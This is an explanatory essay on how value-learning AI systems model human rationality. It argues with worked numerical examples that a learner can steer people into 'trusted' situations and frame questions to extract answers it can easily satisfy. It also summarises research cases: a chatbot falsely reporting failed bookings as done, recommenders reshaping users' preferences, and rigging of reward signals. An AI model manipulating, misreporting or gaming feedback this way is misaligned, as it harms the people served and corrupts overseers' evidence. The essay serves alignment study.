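# Steering people into situations that a value learner's rationality model treats as reliable

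## What does a value learner assume about the people it learns from?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from what they say and do, and acts on it. Researchers took up the idea because human goals are hard to state directly. AI systems are usually given a goal through a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. A system that pursues high numbers can score well by exploiting gaps between the rule and what its designers meant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. If a system could learn the reward function from people instead, nobody would have to write it down correctly in advance.

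People get tired, misread labels and give in to temptation, so a value learner needs a rationality model, which is an account of how preferences turn into behavior, including errors. Some rationality models treat choices people make when they are calm, informed or deliberate as better evidence of preference than other choices. This is sensible as long as the learner can't affect which situations people are in.

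### Preference or mistake?

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses an example to show how little a choice reveals about what someone prefers. Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. She may simply like donuts better, although her route is then odd, because another branch of the same store was closer to where she started. Or she may have wanted to eat at the cafe but given in to temptation when the donuts were a few steps away.

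Psychologists and economists usually model the second story as hyperbolic discounting, in which people overweight whatever they can have right now. Someone with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Evans and colleagues applied two models to the same record of three outings, on which a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A model that treated every deviation from the person's preferences as random noise inferred that the person preferred donuts. A model that allowed for temptation slightly favored the opposite conclusion, giving a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe.

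More observation does not fix this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that working out what a person wants would remain an open problem even for a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Later work proved a version of this formally. A perfect predictor of Alice forecasts the donuts, and an assistant that copies her will order them for her. To serve her better than she serves herself, the assistant needs to know which parts of her behavior to discard. That requires an error model, which Christiano writes "isn't an afterthought" and which more accurate prediction does not supply.

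### What one choice teaches

Putting numbers on Alice's dinner helps show what a rationality model does inside a learner. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward function as a map from complete histories to real numbers, where a complete history is everything a system does and observes from start to finish. Alice's dinner needs only two numbers, one for the cafe and one for the donuts. They represent her preferences formally, without assuming that her brain contains such numbers.

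Because Alice's reward function is unknown, the learner starts with several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. When Alice makes a choice, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. That chance has to come from the rationality model.

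Most of the field uses the Boltzmann model, also known as the noisily rational model. It makes the better option likelier, and more so the wider the gap in reward:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the rewards of the two options, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the better option approaches 1 (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*).

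Suppose the learner considers only two candidates for Alice's values, one in which the cafe is worth 1 to her and the donuts 0, and one in which these are reversed. Based on earlier evenings, it is 80% sure that she prefers the cafe, but then she eats the donuts.

| β | Chance of donuts if she prefers donuts | Chance of donuts if she prefers the cafe | Learner's new probability that she prefers donuts |
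|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 97% |

In the middle row, the donut candidate starts at 0.2 and the choice multiplies it by 0.73, giving about 0.146. The cafe candidate starts at 0.8 and the choice multiplies it by 0.27, giving about 0.215. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives the donut candidate 0.146 out of 0.361, or roughly 40%. At β = 0 both candidates shrink by the same factor, so the learner learns nothing. At β = 5 a single dinner is enough to reverse what the learner had concluded from the earlier evenings.

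In this example, each choice multiplies the odds between the two candidates by *e* raised to the power β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 5. One choice at β = 5 therefore shifts the odds as much as five separate donut choices at β = 1. If Alice's choice that evening was a lapse, the learner with β = 5 becomes nearly certain of something false. Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues support this concern, since overestimating β did more harm in them than underestimating it.

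A designer cannot estimate β from people's choices alone, because β and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, that is, a task in which the researchers already know what the person is trying to achieve. Without one, the designer has to assume a value for β.

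The Boltzmann model is a reasonable default for a designer who knows nothing else about the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that, of all the ways a person could choose while reaching a given average reward, the Boltzmann model adds the fewest further assumptions. But this is weak evidence about how people actually err. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative with as much intuitive appeal, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people reliably pick the best option according to values that fluctuate. Neither model fits Alice at the donut store, because her error, if it was one, was systematic rather than random.

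### Trusting some situations more than others

A single β for every choice is crude, and designers have good reasons to refine it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists time constraints, fading attention and lack of interest among the causes of simple mistakes in human feedback. If people make mistakes when they hurry, a learner that weights hurried and considered answers equally will learn the mistakes along with the preferences.

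Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore let β vary. A language model estimates the probability, *D*, that cognitive bias influenced a given answer, and a formula converts the estimate into a weight:

$$\beta = \text{logistic}\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold θ sets how much suspected bias is needed before the weight β starts to drop, and *k* sets how steeply it drops. β is near 1 for answers that look unbiased and near 0 for answers that look biased. Horter and colleagues also describe earlier work that adjusted β for the difficulty of the setting, using signals such as clicks and time spent.

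A simpler design sorts situations in advance, assigning a low β when people are rushed and a high β when they are calm, well informed or have taken time to deliberate. A trusted situation is one in which the rationality model treats behavior as full or nearly full evidence of preference. Since the learner cannot observe calm or understanding directly, it relies on markers, which are observable signs such as elapsed time or a passed comprehension test. For example, the learner might assign β = 1 to Alice when she is rushed and β = 5 when she has sat for ten minutes with both menus. If she then eats donuts, the learner's probability that she prefers them rises from 20% to 40% in the rushed case, and from 20% to 97% in the unhurried one.

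Evidence on response times gives some reason to doubt that the usual markers of reliability deserve this much trust. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on many psychological experiments in which people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so a quick answer can be more informative than a slow one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave people the same moral dilemmas repeatedly and found that answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average. Hard questions probably explain both the slowness and the inconsistency, so this does not show that making people slow down makes them less reliable, but it does show that a long pause is poor evidence of a settled preference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* adds that even people with perfect information and plenty of time give poor feedback when the thing they are judging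 is hard to evaluate.

Horter and colleagues instead object that sorting by situation discards sound answers that people give under bad conditions. Someone with statistical training may well answer a trick question correctly, and that answer should count. Their method therefore scores the answer a person chose rather than the scenario as a whole.

All of these designs can use a fixed rule for assigning β. The value of β can still vary between situations, but the rule connecting markers to β is set before learning starts and never changes. The learner updates its probabilities over reward functions with every choice it observes, but it never updates which situations it treats as reliable. No run of strange results can lead it to conclude that a choice made with ten quiet minutes and two menus is less reliable than the designer thought. "Hand-coded" adds only that a person wrote the rule, and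 a rule produced by another program can be just as fixed.

### Two families of systems that contain such models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the more familiar family of methods, and it was behind the success of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preference data, typically by asking people which of two responses they prefer, and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers now combine RLHF with other training methods, but Lambert still considers it the main way to fit models to human preferences.

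The rationality model is used in the second step, where developers usually train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β left at 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, stress that developers can't avoid making some such assumption, whether or not they state it, and that it covers what people base their choices on as well as how noisy those choices are. When people compare two stretches of driving, for example, they might favor the one that collected more reward along the way or the one in which the driver made better decisions. A learner that assumes the wrong basis can end up with a poor copy of their reward function.

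Standard RLHF thus has a rationality model but treats no situation as more reliable than another, since it gives every comparison the same β. This assumption is odd because the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data as judgments that people make under time pressure and possible ambiguity. The data may also reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Weights that depend on the situation are a proposed improvement, but so far they are more common in research papers than in ordinary practice.

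The other family treats the person as a participant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, a human and a robot act in the same environment, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot's goal is always to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without adopting the goal of getting coffee for itself.

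In the smallest example, a robot watches a human make two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it estimates that paperclips carry 60% of the value and staples 40%, then 90 paperclips are worth 54 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes paperclips. At an even split, 90 paperclips are worth only 45, so it makes the mixed batch. It switches to making only paperclips when their estimated share of the value passes about 56%, so a modest change in its estimate from two items can change its whole output.

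In an assistance game, the assistant also needs a rationality model to interpret people's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the simplest kind of robot for these games, which assumes that the human follows a Boltzmann model with a fixed β and updates its probabilities after each human action. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on people's feedback. It also lists the need for an accurate model of human behavior among the difficulties in solving such games. The assistant can learn about the true reward only from what people do.

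### Learning while acting

The office-supplies game has a learning phase and then a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone and receives no further evidence. In Lambert's three-step description of RLHF, people likewise compare responses first, then the reward model is fixed, and then optimization begins. Errors in the rationality model still do damage in this setup, but nothing the system does in the final phase can change what it has learned about people.

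Other systems learn while they act. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> structures. In one episode it builds the walls too high, the human breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case, in which human and assistant act, earn reward and learn in every round, so each human action both advances the task and gives the assistant information. The paper's guarantees assume that the whole sequence of the human's preferences is fixed before play begins, so they do not cover an assistant that changes what people want.

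An assistant that keeps learning can take corrections, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that a person who stays involved can repair a faulty reward function once the system starts to exploit it. But they also note that when a system maximizes its reward function while still learning it, human feedback becomes a target of optimization, because the system's actions affect what evidence it receives.

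Some value learners act while they learn and use a fixed rule to decide in which situations people's choices are reliable evidence of their preferences. Such a learner can steer people into those situations and then influence what they choose. Under its rationality model, it treats those choices as their true preferences and gives them nearly full weight. Because the rule is fixed, nothing the learner observes later can lead it to revise the rule.

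## How does a learner gain by moving people into situations it trusts?

If a learner steers a person into a situation it trusts, the person's answer will greatly change the probabilities it assigns to different reward functions. The learner can also shape that answer, for instance through the wording of the question or the conversation beforehand, to make a reward function on which it can score well seem more likely. Maximizing a score that depends on its final conclusions is enough to lead the learner to do this, even if it has no goal of deceiving anyone.

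*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that an agent still learning its future values has a motive to manipulate the process that selects them, because it is acting on its current values in the meantime. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) extends this worry to assistance games. If the learner models people as perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate them, it can get them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximize.

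The argument applies even if the learner doesn't model people as perfectly rational, and few designers would model them that way. When the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor objected in the comments, Armstrong replied that the learner only has to model the human decision "in that specific instance" as rational. A trusted situation is such an instance, and the designer has written it into the model in advance.

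### Two models and one score

Taylor tried to pin the argument down by writing out the learner that Armstrong seemed to be describing, though Armstrong did not accept the result as his model. Taylor's learner contains two models of the same person. The predictive model, *P*, forecasts what the person will do. The interpretive model, *Q*, turns what the person did into probabilities over reward functions. In the notation used for Alice's dinner, with *r* for a candidate reward function, the learner ranks its possible actions by this score:

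$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{w} P(w \mid a, h) \sum_{r} Q(r \mid h, a)\; r(w)$$

Here *a* is the learner's action, *h* is what the person does in response, and *w* is the outcome. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *r*(*w*) is how good the outcome is according to one candidate reward function.
- *Q*(*r* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that the learner will give that candidate once it has seen the person do *h*. Summing over the candidates gives the reward the learner will expect under the preferences it has inferred.
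- *P*(*w* | *a*, *h*) is the chance of each outcome, given what both of them did.
- *P*(*h* | *a*) is the chance that the person responds in that way.

The inferred probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

$$Q(r \mid h, a) = \frac{Q(r)\,Q(h \mid r, a)}{\sum_{r'} Q(r')\,Q(h \mid r', a)}$$

*Q*(*r*) is the learner's starting probability for a candidate, and *Q*(*h* | *r*, *a*) is the rationality model.

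The learner's action can raise the score in three ways. The ordinary way is through *P*(*w* | *a*, *h*), since good actions bring about good outcomes. Steering works through *Q*(*h* | *r*, *a*), because in a trusted situation the candidates for *r* assign very different probabilities to the same answer, which makes that answer strong evidence. Shaping works through *P*(*h* | *a*), because changing the wording of a question changes which answer the person is likely to give. A fixed rule that looks only at markers of calm will assign a calm person the same reliability whether the question was neutral or loaded.

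The two models can contradict each other. In Taylor's illustration, *P* correctly predicts that someone given heroin will ask for more, while *Q* implies that they probably won't. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano called separate models "quite weird", and people disagree about whether a sensibly built learner would contain them. The example below assumes that it does.

### A worked example

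Suppose the learner is an assistant that plans how a person spends their free evenings. The person has one of two preferences, E or H. Under E, they want to be entertained, which is easy to satisfy because the assistant has an endless supply of shows. Under H, they want to learn the piano, which is hard to satisfy because the assistant can do little beyond booking lessons. Serving E to someone who prefers E is worth 10, serving H to someone who prefers H is worth 1, and serving the wrong preference is worth 0. The assistant starts by giving each preference a 50% probability.

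Under *Q*, a hurried answer is a coin flip and a calm answer is 99% accurate. Under *P*, a calm person answers E 30% of the time if the assistant asks neutrally, and 90% of the time if it frames the question, perhaps by asking what would help them unwind after such a long week.

Taylor's learner acts once, but this one asks and then serves. Its action is therefore a whole plan, which includes serving whatever looks best after each answer.

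In the **hurried** situation, both answers are equally likely under *Q* whichever preference the person has, so the probabilities stay at 50:50. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for serving E and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for serving H, so the learner serves E whatever the person says. Its score is 5.00.

**Calm, unframed.** If the person answers E, the learner becomes 99% sure of E. It serves E and expects 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the person answers H, it becomes 99% sure of H. Serving E would now be worth only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so it serves H and expects 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Weighting the two cases by the forecast from *P* gives

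$$0.3 \times 9.9 + 0.7 \times 0.99 = 2.97 + 0.693 \approx 3.66$$

**Calm, framed.** The learner draws the same conclusions from each answer as before, and only the forecast changes:

$$0.9 \times 9.9 + 0.1 \times 0.99 = 8.91 + 0.099 \approx 9.01$$

The figures so far are the learner's own estimates. Working out what the person really gets takes two more assumptions. The first is that *Q* is right about neutral questions, so unframed calm answers are 99% accurate. If *p* is the true chance that the person prefers E, they will answer E with probability 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.30 gives *p* = 0.29/0.98, or about 29.6%. The second assumption is that framed answers are independent of real preference, so people answer E 90% of the time whatever they want.

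- Hurried: the learner always serves E, which is worth 0.296 × 10 ≈ 2.96.
- Calm, unframed: people who prefer E get it 99% of the time, and so do people who prefer H. The value is 0.296 × 0.99 × 10 + 0.704 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 2.93 + 0.70 = 3.63.
- Calm, framed: people who prefer E get it 90% of the time, but people who prefer H get it only 10% of the time. The value is 0.296 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.704 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 2.66 + 0.07 = 2.73.

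| Plan | Learner's score | True value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 5.00 | 2.96 |
| Calm, unframed | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| Calm, framed | 9.01 | 2.73 |

The learner picks the framed question, which is the worst of the three plans for the person. It ranks the honest question last, though its score for that plan is almost exactly right.

### Where the gain comes from

Framing a question doesn't raise the learner's score while the person is hurried. The assistant could word a hurried question so that everyone answered E, and the learner's probabilities would still be 50:50 and its score 5.00. Once the person is calm, the same framing adds 5.35 points, for a score of 9.01 instead of 3.66. A designer who tells the learner to discount bad answers and rely on good ones therefore also shows it where influencing people will raise its score.

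If the assistant had no way to frame the question, it would keep the person hurried, because its expected reward would be 5.00 rather than 3.66. *P* forecasts that 70% of calm people will answer H, and after that answer the learner can expect at most 0.99. As long as nobody gives an answer that *Q* counts as evidence, it can keep serving E and assume an even chance of being right. In ordinary decision theory, free information never lowers the expected reward of someone who decides alone, but that result assumes the same probabilities for forecasting an answer and interpreting it. Here the probabilities differ, because a 50:50 start and 99% accuracy imply that half of calm people will answer E, while *P* forecasts 30%.

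The learner can gain from steering even if framing works on far fewer than nine in ten people. If a share *q* of calm people answer E, the learner's score is 0.99 + 8.91*q*, which passes 5.00 when *q* reaches about 45%. Raising the share from 30% to just over 45% would be enough to make the learner prefer calm to hurry.

The ranking of the two bad plans for the person is less robust. Framing comes out slightly worse than hurry (2.73 against 2.96) because one person in ten still answers H at random, and some of those people wanted E. If framing worked on everyone, the two plans would be equally bad. The more robust result is that both fall short of the true value of 3.63 that an honest answer would have given. Framing also leaves the learner with less accurate beliefs. After a framed answer of E, it is 99% sure that the person wants E, though the real probability is still 29.6%, and a single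 calm answer of H would only bring it back to 50:50.

The learner's incentive also depends heavily on the difference between the two rewards, 10 and 1. If both preferences were worth 10, either calm answer would give the learner 9.9. It would still gain by calming people, but not by influencing which answer they gave. *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* makes the general point that a learner told to maximize whatever the human agrees to will seek agreement to the reward function on which it can most easily reach a high value.

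A person's behavior doesn't determine how one candidate's units compare with another's, so the 10 and the 1 may not be on a common scale. Armstrong agrees in the discussion under a later post, *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, and says that the rewards should be normalized before they are compared. Normalization would help if the gap came only from the choice of units, but the gap can also come from what the assistant is able to provide. Suppose complete satisfaction counts as 10 under both preferences, and the assistant can provide everything an E person wants but only a tenth of what an H person wants. The rewards it can reach are again 10 and 1, so it still has an incentive to frame.

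### Steering without shaping

Moving people into informative situations is often harmless, and roboticists have built systems that do it on purpose. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a simulated self-driving car to test whether a nearby driver was paying attention by nudging towards the driver's lane or inching forward at an intersection. An attentive driver would react, typically by slowing down, while a distracted one would carry on. The car used a model of how each kind of driver behaves to update, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the driver was attentive. In both simulation and a user study, it judged drivers' attentiveness more accurately than a car that only watched. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) applies the same idea to robots dealing with several people at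 once.

Two features of the car's design keep it from going further. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's internal state stays fixed, so the car can reveal inattention but cannot plan to cause it. And the information-gathering part of the reward measures only the drop in uncertainty, whatever the answer is. A learner with that reward would also prefer calm in the evenings example, because a calm answer removes about 0.92 of its 1 bit of uncertainty. But it would gain the same 0.92 bits from an E as from an H, so it would have no reason to push for either. Shaping becomes worthwhile when the learner is scored on what it can do with the conclusion. The car's full reward does include a driving goal, which Sadigh and colleagues add partly for safety.

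An assistant that fully shares a person's goals may still want to control what that person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between this kind of machine and one built around graphics chips on the person's behalf, but it doesn't know which kind they generally prefer. So it alters the display to make one computer look like a graphics machine, and watches which one the person picks. This is a pure case of steering because the assistant creates a choice that its model can interpret and has no stake in the result. The incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer.

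A second example from Emmons and colleagues comes closer to the idea of a trusted situation. A person must choose between two settings for a command, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. A person who follows the Boltzmann model makes fewer mistakes when the gap in value between the options is bigger. With the summary, the person always acts on a gap of 4, the average of 1 and 7. At β = 1, this leads to an expected reward of about 3.93, compared with 3.86 for the manual, so the assistant is right to show the summary even though it gives the person less information.

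Steering alone also helps in the evenings example. Moving the person from a hurried situation to a calm one and asking neutrally raises the true value from 2.96 to 3.63. A ban on steering would therefore rule out this good plan as well as the bad one, and would leave the learner with the hurried plan, which it already preferred to an honest question.

### Calm, informed and deliberate

Suppose Alice's assistant trusts any order she places after ten minutes with both menus to show what she prefers, and donuts are much easier for it to provide than a good vegetarian dinner. It waits until she sits down, then spends the ten minutes chatting pleasantly about her hard week and how fresh the donuts are at this hour. She orders donuts, and the assistant becomes nearly certain that she prefers them. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks what happens when a pleasant, low-key ten-minute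 conversation is the same thing as brainwashing. People see nothing wrong with such a conversation partly because no human can yet overwhelm most others that quickly.

In the case of informed choice, a hospital assistant might trust what patients say about end-of-life care once they have passed a comprehension test. It could explain the options accurately, wait for the patient to pass, and then show a form with one option already selected. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* tested forms like this with cancer patients in China. When life-extending care was preselected, 66% of patients chose it, compared with 37.2% when nothing was. Preselecting comfort care raised the share choosing it from 16.3% to 32.6%. The study concluded that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment, but a learner with the 99% rule would record a near-certain preference for each of them.

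A committee can deliberate and still be steered to a result. Members of a large flying club voted through an agenda to decide which aircraft to buy. Only one member knew that the agenda was designed to lead to the fleet that member preferred, and the club chose that fleet. One meeting can't establish that the agenda was the cause, but *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of the episode, concluded that control of the agenda alone can determine a group's decision in some circumstances. A learner might well treat a meeting, a discussion and a recorded vote as signs of deliberation. If it also prepares the agenda, all three will be present whichever result it has planned for.

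These assistants don't have to fake any markers, because Alice really is calm, the patient understands the options, and the club discussed its purchase. The markers detect the conditions the designer cared about, but not what else the learner did while those conditions held.

### Lying, tampering and changing what people want

A learner could follow the 9.01 plan without ever saying anything false. When the assistant asks the framed question about free evenings, the person may know what both options involve, and even that the assistant chose its words carefully, and still answer E. Lying is the most familiar way for an AI system to get a good response it hasn't earned. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. When the booking tool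 failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and rated that answer well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, which describes what the booking chatbot did but need not describe the framed question.

The same paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, which it defines as influencing a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. Some shaping would count as manipulation by this definition, but a designer who wanted to forbid it would first have to specify which influences bypass reasoning. Armstrong's essay *AI safety* points out that tricks would be easy to define and exclude if people were clearly defined agents, which they aren't. The learner's own model doesn't help identify such influences, since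 it rates the framed answer as 99% accurate.

Steering people also differs from tampering with the record, because steering leaves the record accurate. *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot with a switch that a human sets to "tidy" or "cook". Cooking earns more reward, so the robot might set the switch to "cook" itself, but an honest log of who touched the switch would expose this tampering. The robot might instead influence the human to choose "cook", which gains it just as much and keeps the log accurate. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a simpler example, in which a forum bot earns reward for admitting users who know a password. The bot can tell users the password and then ask them for it. Its records are all correct, but knowing the password is no longer evidence that a user has a right to enter.

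Researchers define tampering differently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "feedback tampering" broadly, for an agent that influences how its reward function is trained or updated, so shaping someone's answers could qualify. Williams and colleagues use "feedback gaming" for the behavior of their chatbots, which exploited a flaw in how users gave ratings, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. Under either definition, protecting the stored answers from alteration does not stop a learner from influencing people before they answer.

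An AI system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who at first would hate to be shown conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original standards and each later one scores +100 by his new standards, so a system that maximizes the total of his reactions at the time will convert him. It is then unclear whether the earlier or the later Bob should count. The evenings example avoids this problem because the framed question doesn't change what the person wants. The chance that they prefer E is 29.6% both before and after it, and someone who wanted piano lessons still wants them but gets shows instead.

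Armstrong's *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, written after the exchange with Taylor, shows that a learner may be unable to tell these two cases apart. In his model, an AI chooses whether to force heroin on someone. It assumes that people always act rationally and that their preferences are a historical fact it cannot change. At first it is over 90% sure that heroin is bad for this person, so it leaves them alone. Then it learns that the person will desperately seek more heroin if it forces the drug on them, and will moderately avoid it otherwise. Only one of its candidate reward functions fits both facts. In that function, the person strongly likes heroin when it is forced on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise, so forcing scores 2 and not forcing scores 1. The AI therefore forces the drug on them, which is worse than what it did when it predicted their behavior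 less accurately.

Anyone watching would say that the drug had overwritten the person's preferences. In the AI's model, the person always had this conditional taste and the AI has only discovered it. The AI could not correct this mistake by studying the behavior more closely. In the comments, Armstrong suggests a case that has the same formal structure but that nobody would call manipulation, in which the person is given a single sock instead of heroin and then goes looking for another one.

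## Would a learner that believes its own human model do this?

The evenings assistant gains from its loaded question because it predicts answers with one model of the person and interprets them with another. If it used the interpretive model for both, it would expect to gain no more from loaded wording than from neutral wording. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor made this argument against Stuart Armstrong in 2016, and they were right about the kind of learner they had in mind. It is less clear that developers build that kind of learner, or that the learner stays that way once developers start improving it.

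### The exchange of 2016

Armstrong expected an assistance-game learner to push people into confirming a reward function that is easy to satisfy. He didn't think a richer model of people would prevent this, because he expected a learner that weighed several accounts of human error to manipulate the choice between them too, and end up with whatever definition of "bias" suited it.

Arbital, a wiki that carried early writing on AI alignment, describes a delivery robot that is 60% sure its user wants a parcel at home and 40% sure they want it at the office. One route passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. A robot that pursues only its best guess will detour to avoid the user, because a correction would send it to the office, which is worth nothing according to that guess. The remedy is to treat what the user wants as a question of fact that later observations can help answer. Guessing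 is then worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1, provided the user answers reliably, so the robot heads for the restaurant.

Armstrong replied that this depends on how the designer defines the fact. Suppose the office trip uses more energy, and "the user wants home delivery" means only that the user says "home" when asked. The robot will then make the user say "home" if it can. Christiano thought a designer would have to make a special effort to set things up like this. In the usual design, the user has a preference before the robot does anything, and the robot reasons back from the user's words to the preference that caused them, so making the user say "home" doesn't make home the right place to deliver.

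Christiano then tried to produce the failure with a deliberately bad model. The learner believes that anyone who says they like death really does, and it could easily get people to say they like death. If it updates on the statement, it must think the statement reflects a preference the person already had. It can't also think that its own action would produce the statement whatever the person preferred, so it sees no point in the action. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," he wrote. He allowed two exceptions, neither of which he expected a designer to choose. The designer could dictate what the learner concludes from each observation instead of giving it a model, or could use a model in which the learner's actions affect the person's preferences.

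Taylor gave a numerical example of a similar case. Her learner starts with a 40% probability that a person likes heroin, and it believes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just had the drug. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. Forcing it on the person therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the learner doesn't do it. A real person would probably ask for more after a dose, but the learner predicts only a 44% chance (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) that they will say they like heroin, the same as if it had done nothing.

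### What a learner with one model can expect

Christiano's argument rests on a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before making an observation, a learner can't expect the observation to move its probabilities in a particular direction, because if it did expect that, it should have moved them already. For a learner that uses *Q* to forecast as well as to interpret, the rule follows in one line:

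$$\sum_h Q(h \mid a)\,Q(r \mid h, a) = \sum_h Q(r)\,Q(h \mid r, a) = Q(r)$$

The left-hand side is the probability the learner expects, on average, to assign to candidate *r* after taking action *a* and seeing the response *h*. Bayes' rule turns each of its terms into the corresponding term in the middle expression. For any given *r*, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, which leaves the starting probability *Q*(*r*), which doesn't depend on the action. This requires that the learner use the same *Q* to forecast and interpret responses, and that the person's preference not depend on *a*.

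The evenings assistant starts at 50:50 and takes calm answers to be 99% accurate. With one model, it must forecast that half of calm people will answer E, however it words the question. It expects 9.9 after an E and 0.99 after an H, so either way of asking calmly scores

$$0.5 \times 9.9 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 5.445$$

A hurried answer still tells it nothing and still scores 5.00.

| Plan | Score with separate models | Score with one model | True value to the person |
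|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.96 |
| Calm, unframed | 3.66 | 5.445 | 3.63 |
| Calm, framed | 9.01 | 5.445 | 2.73 |

The learner with one model moves people into the calm situation to get the information, and its model predicts no gain from framing. Christiano and Taylor's reply therefore removes the incentive for shaping but not for steering. In this example, steering is good for the person as long as the wording stays neutral.

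The tie between the two calm plans is easily broken, though. A learner that is indifferent to loaded wording will use it for any trivial reason, such as saving a few words. It can also bias people's answers as a side effect of calming them down. Suppose the only way to calm people down is a friendly chat about their long week, and the same chat tilts their answers. The learner will have the chat, since it values that plan at 5.445 and the alternative at 5.00, and the true value will fall from 2.96 to 2.73. Conservation of expected evidence constrains the learner's forecasts but not what people actually do. In the example, 90% of people answer E after the chat, so the learner's average probability for E rises from 50% to about 89%, which it did not expect.

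A better *Q* would break the tie in favor of the neutral question. If *Q* included the fact that 90% of people answer E to the loaded question whatever they want, the answer would carry no information and the plan to ask it would score 5.00.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using causal diagrams. They consider an agent that is rewarded according to a person's real preferences and treats what the person tells it purely as evidence about those preferences. Under their assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. They add that this isn't always benign, since an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to find out what they want.

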